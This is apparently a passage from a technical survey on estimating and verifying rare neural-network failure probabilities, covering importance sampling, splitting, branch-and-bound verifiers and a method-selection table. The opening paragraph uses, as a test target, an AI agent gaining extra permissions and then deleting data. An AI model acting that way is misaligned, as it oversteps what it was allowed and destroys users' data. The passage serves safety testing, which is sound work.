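A trained proposal can still miss failures. If the surrogate scores some kinds of failure too low, training moves probability away from them, so they almost never appear in a sample but have very large weights when they do. The effective sample size can still look healthy, because it depends only on the sampled replies. A surrogate that also favours some harmless replies does less damage, since it only wastes samples. For a failure such as an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the researchers suggest rewarding the deletion command alone, because every such failure must contain it.

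### Combining levels with importance weights

Splitting can also find the regions on which an importance sampler should concentrate. Norden and colleagues did this with OpenPilot, training a normalizing flow on the failures from a splitting run. Helal and Elvira combine the two at every level in a method called subset adaptive importance sampling. It keeps several proposals, each with its own mean and covariance, and repeats these steps:

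1. Draw samples from all the proposals and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level from the scores of the samples that passed the previous one, as in subset simulation.
3. Weight each sample by f(x) divided by the average density of all the proposals at x.
4. Move each proposal towards the high-weight samples above the new level.

The run ends when the level reaches the failure threshold, and the final estimate reuses samples from earlier rounds. Averaging the densities in step 3 keeps a sample's weight moderate if at least one proposal covers its location. Earlier methods of this kind used a single proposal, which Helal and Elvira say can converge on one region and neglect the others.

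The paper reports lower errors with fewer samples than competing methods on standard engineering problems. However, it defines high-dimensional as more than 20 inputs, while a small image has 784. A full covariance matrix for 784 inputs has 307,720 separate entries, too many to estimate well from a few thousand samples. The method blends in a simpler covariance to reduce this problem, but the importance weights could still degenerate for large networks.

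### Proving that there are no failures

A verifier computes bounds on the network's output over a whole set of inputs. If the upper bound on the score is below the failure threshold, no input in the set can fail. If the bounds are too loose to decide this, the verifier can split the set into smaller parts and bound each one separately. Repeating this until every part is settled is called branch and bound.

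Bounds can also help train a network. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter developed a method that constructs a simple convex shape containing every output that small changes to an image can produce. Training then reduces the worst error within that shape. If every output in the shape gives the correct classification, the image is certified robust to those changes. Otherwise, the image may still be robust, because the shape also contains outputs that those changes cannot produce.

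Webb and colleagues used this training for the digit classifier that they tracked with splitting, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared the splitting estimates with the certificates on the same 50 images. As with DeepPoly and the splitting test of Tit and colleagues, the certified share is a lower bound on the share of robust images, and the share with a splitting estimate of zero is an upper bound. The upper bound holds even if the particles move poorly, because false zeros only raise it. Lowering the floor below which an estimate counts as zero can tighten the upper bound, but the user has no direct control over how closely the convex shape fits the real outputs.

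The certificates ran out of memory at pixel changes of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 until the 32nd round of robust training. Splitting worked in every case and showed that most of the images were already robust to changes of 0.1 before this training began. The training made failures rarer at 0.2, but at 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 rounds. A yes-or-no certificate for changes of 0.1 could not have shown these trends.

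Verifiers have improved since that comparison. In 2019 Webb and colleagues wrote that exact verifiers could not handle common image classifiers with hundreds of inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, list α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou as the leading tools in recent international competitions, and all three use branch and bound. Newer algorithms bound many parts of the problem at once on a graphics processor. They can also split on the network's hidden units instead of its inputs. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, so the verifier can treat the two cases separately. But deciding whether a ReLU network has a failing input is NP-complete, so the worst-case time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

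### Guaranteed bounds on a probability

Branch and bound can also limit how often a network fails. Take two inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a score equal to their sum, with failure at 1.8. The true failure probability is 2%. Within any box, the score lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends, so each box is certainly safe, certainly failing or undecided. The algorithm halves each side of the undecided boxes and tries again:

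| Width of a box | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 25% |
| 1/4 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 1/8 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 1/16 | 1.2% | 3.9% |

The lower bound is the probability of the boxes that certainly fail, and the upper bound adds the undecided ones. Both hold with certainty, unlike a confidence interval. Boetius and colleagues call methods with this guarantee "sound" and methods whose answer holds only with a stated probability "probably sound". Their own algorithm uses tighter bounds on the network's output and processes many boxes in parallel. On a set of problems with the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier algorithm.

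Rare failures are not necessarily harder for this approach. With five inputs, a cube-shaped failure region with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is 1% as wide as the input range, and halving each input seven times gives boxes narrower than that. The number of inputs matters far more. An image would need an unmanageable number of boxes, as with the cubes of Bernard and colleagues. Splitting on hidden units avoids this for yes-or-no questions, but the resulting parts are not boxes, and their probabilities are hard to compute in high dimension.

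*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact share of failing inputs with an ordinary verifier. The verifier checks whether each part of the input set contains a failing input and whether it contains a safe one. If a part contains both, the method splits it in half and checks each half the same way. In a small example with two input variables rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of 10,201 points failed, or 87.7%. The paper proves that this counting problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind. The exact method already can't handle moderately large networks.

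Their faster version, CountingProVe, samples failing inputs and splits the input set at their median, so that each half contains about half of the failures. It keeps one half at random and repeats this until an exact count is possible. After s splits, the count times 2ˢ is correct on average. The algorithm divides it by a safety factor 2^β and reports the lowest result from several repetitions. By Markov's inequality, the chance that t independent repetitions are all too high is at most 2^(−βt), which is about one in 1,000 for β = 1 and t = 10. The result is a lower bound on the failure rate, so it can show that a network fails too often but not that it fails rarely enough.

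### Choosing a method

The table assumes the tester has stated the input distribution. The probability limits are rough because they depend on the number of kernel moves and the amount of training.

| Source of randomness | Access to the network | Failure probability | Need for proof | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Outputs only | Above about 10⁻³ | No | Plain sampling |
| Any number of inputs, with a known direction of failure | Outputs; gradients help to find the direction | Below 10⁻³ | No | Importance sampling with a shifted mean |
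| Up to about 20 inputs, several failure regions | Scores | Below 10⁻³ | No | Subset adaptive importance sampling, or splitting with many particles |
| Hundreds of inputs or more | Scores | Below 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | No | Splitting with Crank–Nicolson moves |
| Hundreds of inputs or more, slow mixing | Gradients | Below about 10⁻⁷ | No | Splitting with gradient moves and a rising penalty |
| Replies to one prompt, with a surrogate that covers every kind of failure | Weights that can be trained | Below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ | No | Iterative Unalignment |
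| Replies to one prompt, failure builds up gradually | Partial replies and hidden states | Below about 10⁻⁵ | No | Weighted Ensemble |
| About five inputs | Weights | Any | Yes | Branch and bound on the probability |
| Hundreds of inputs or more | Weights | Any | Yes | A yes-or-no verifier, with splitting for the cases it leaves undecided |
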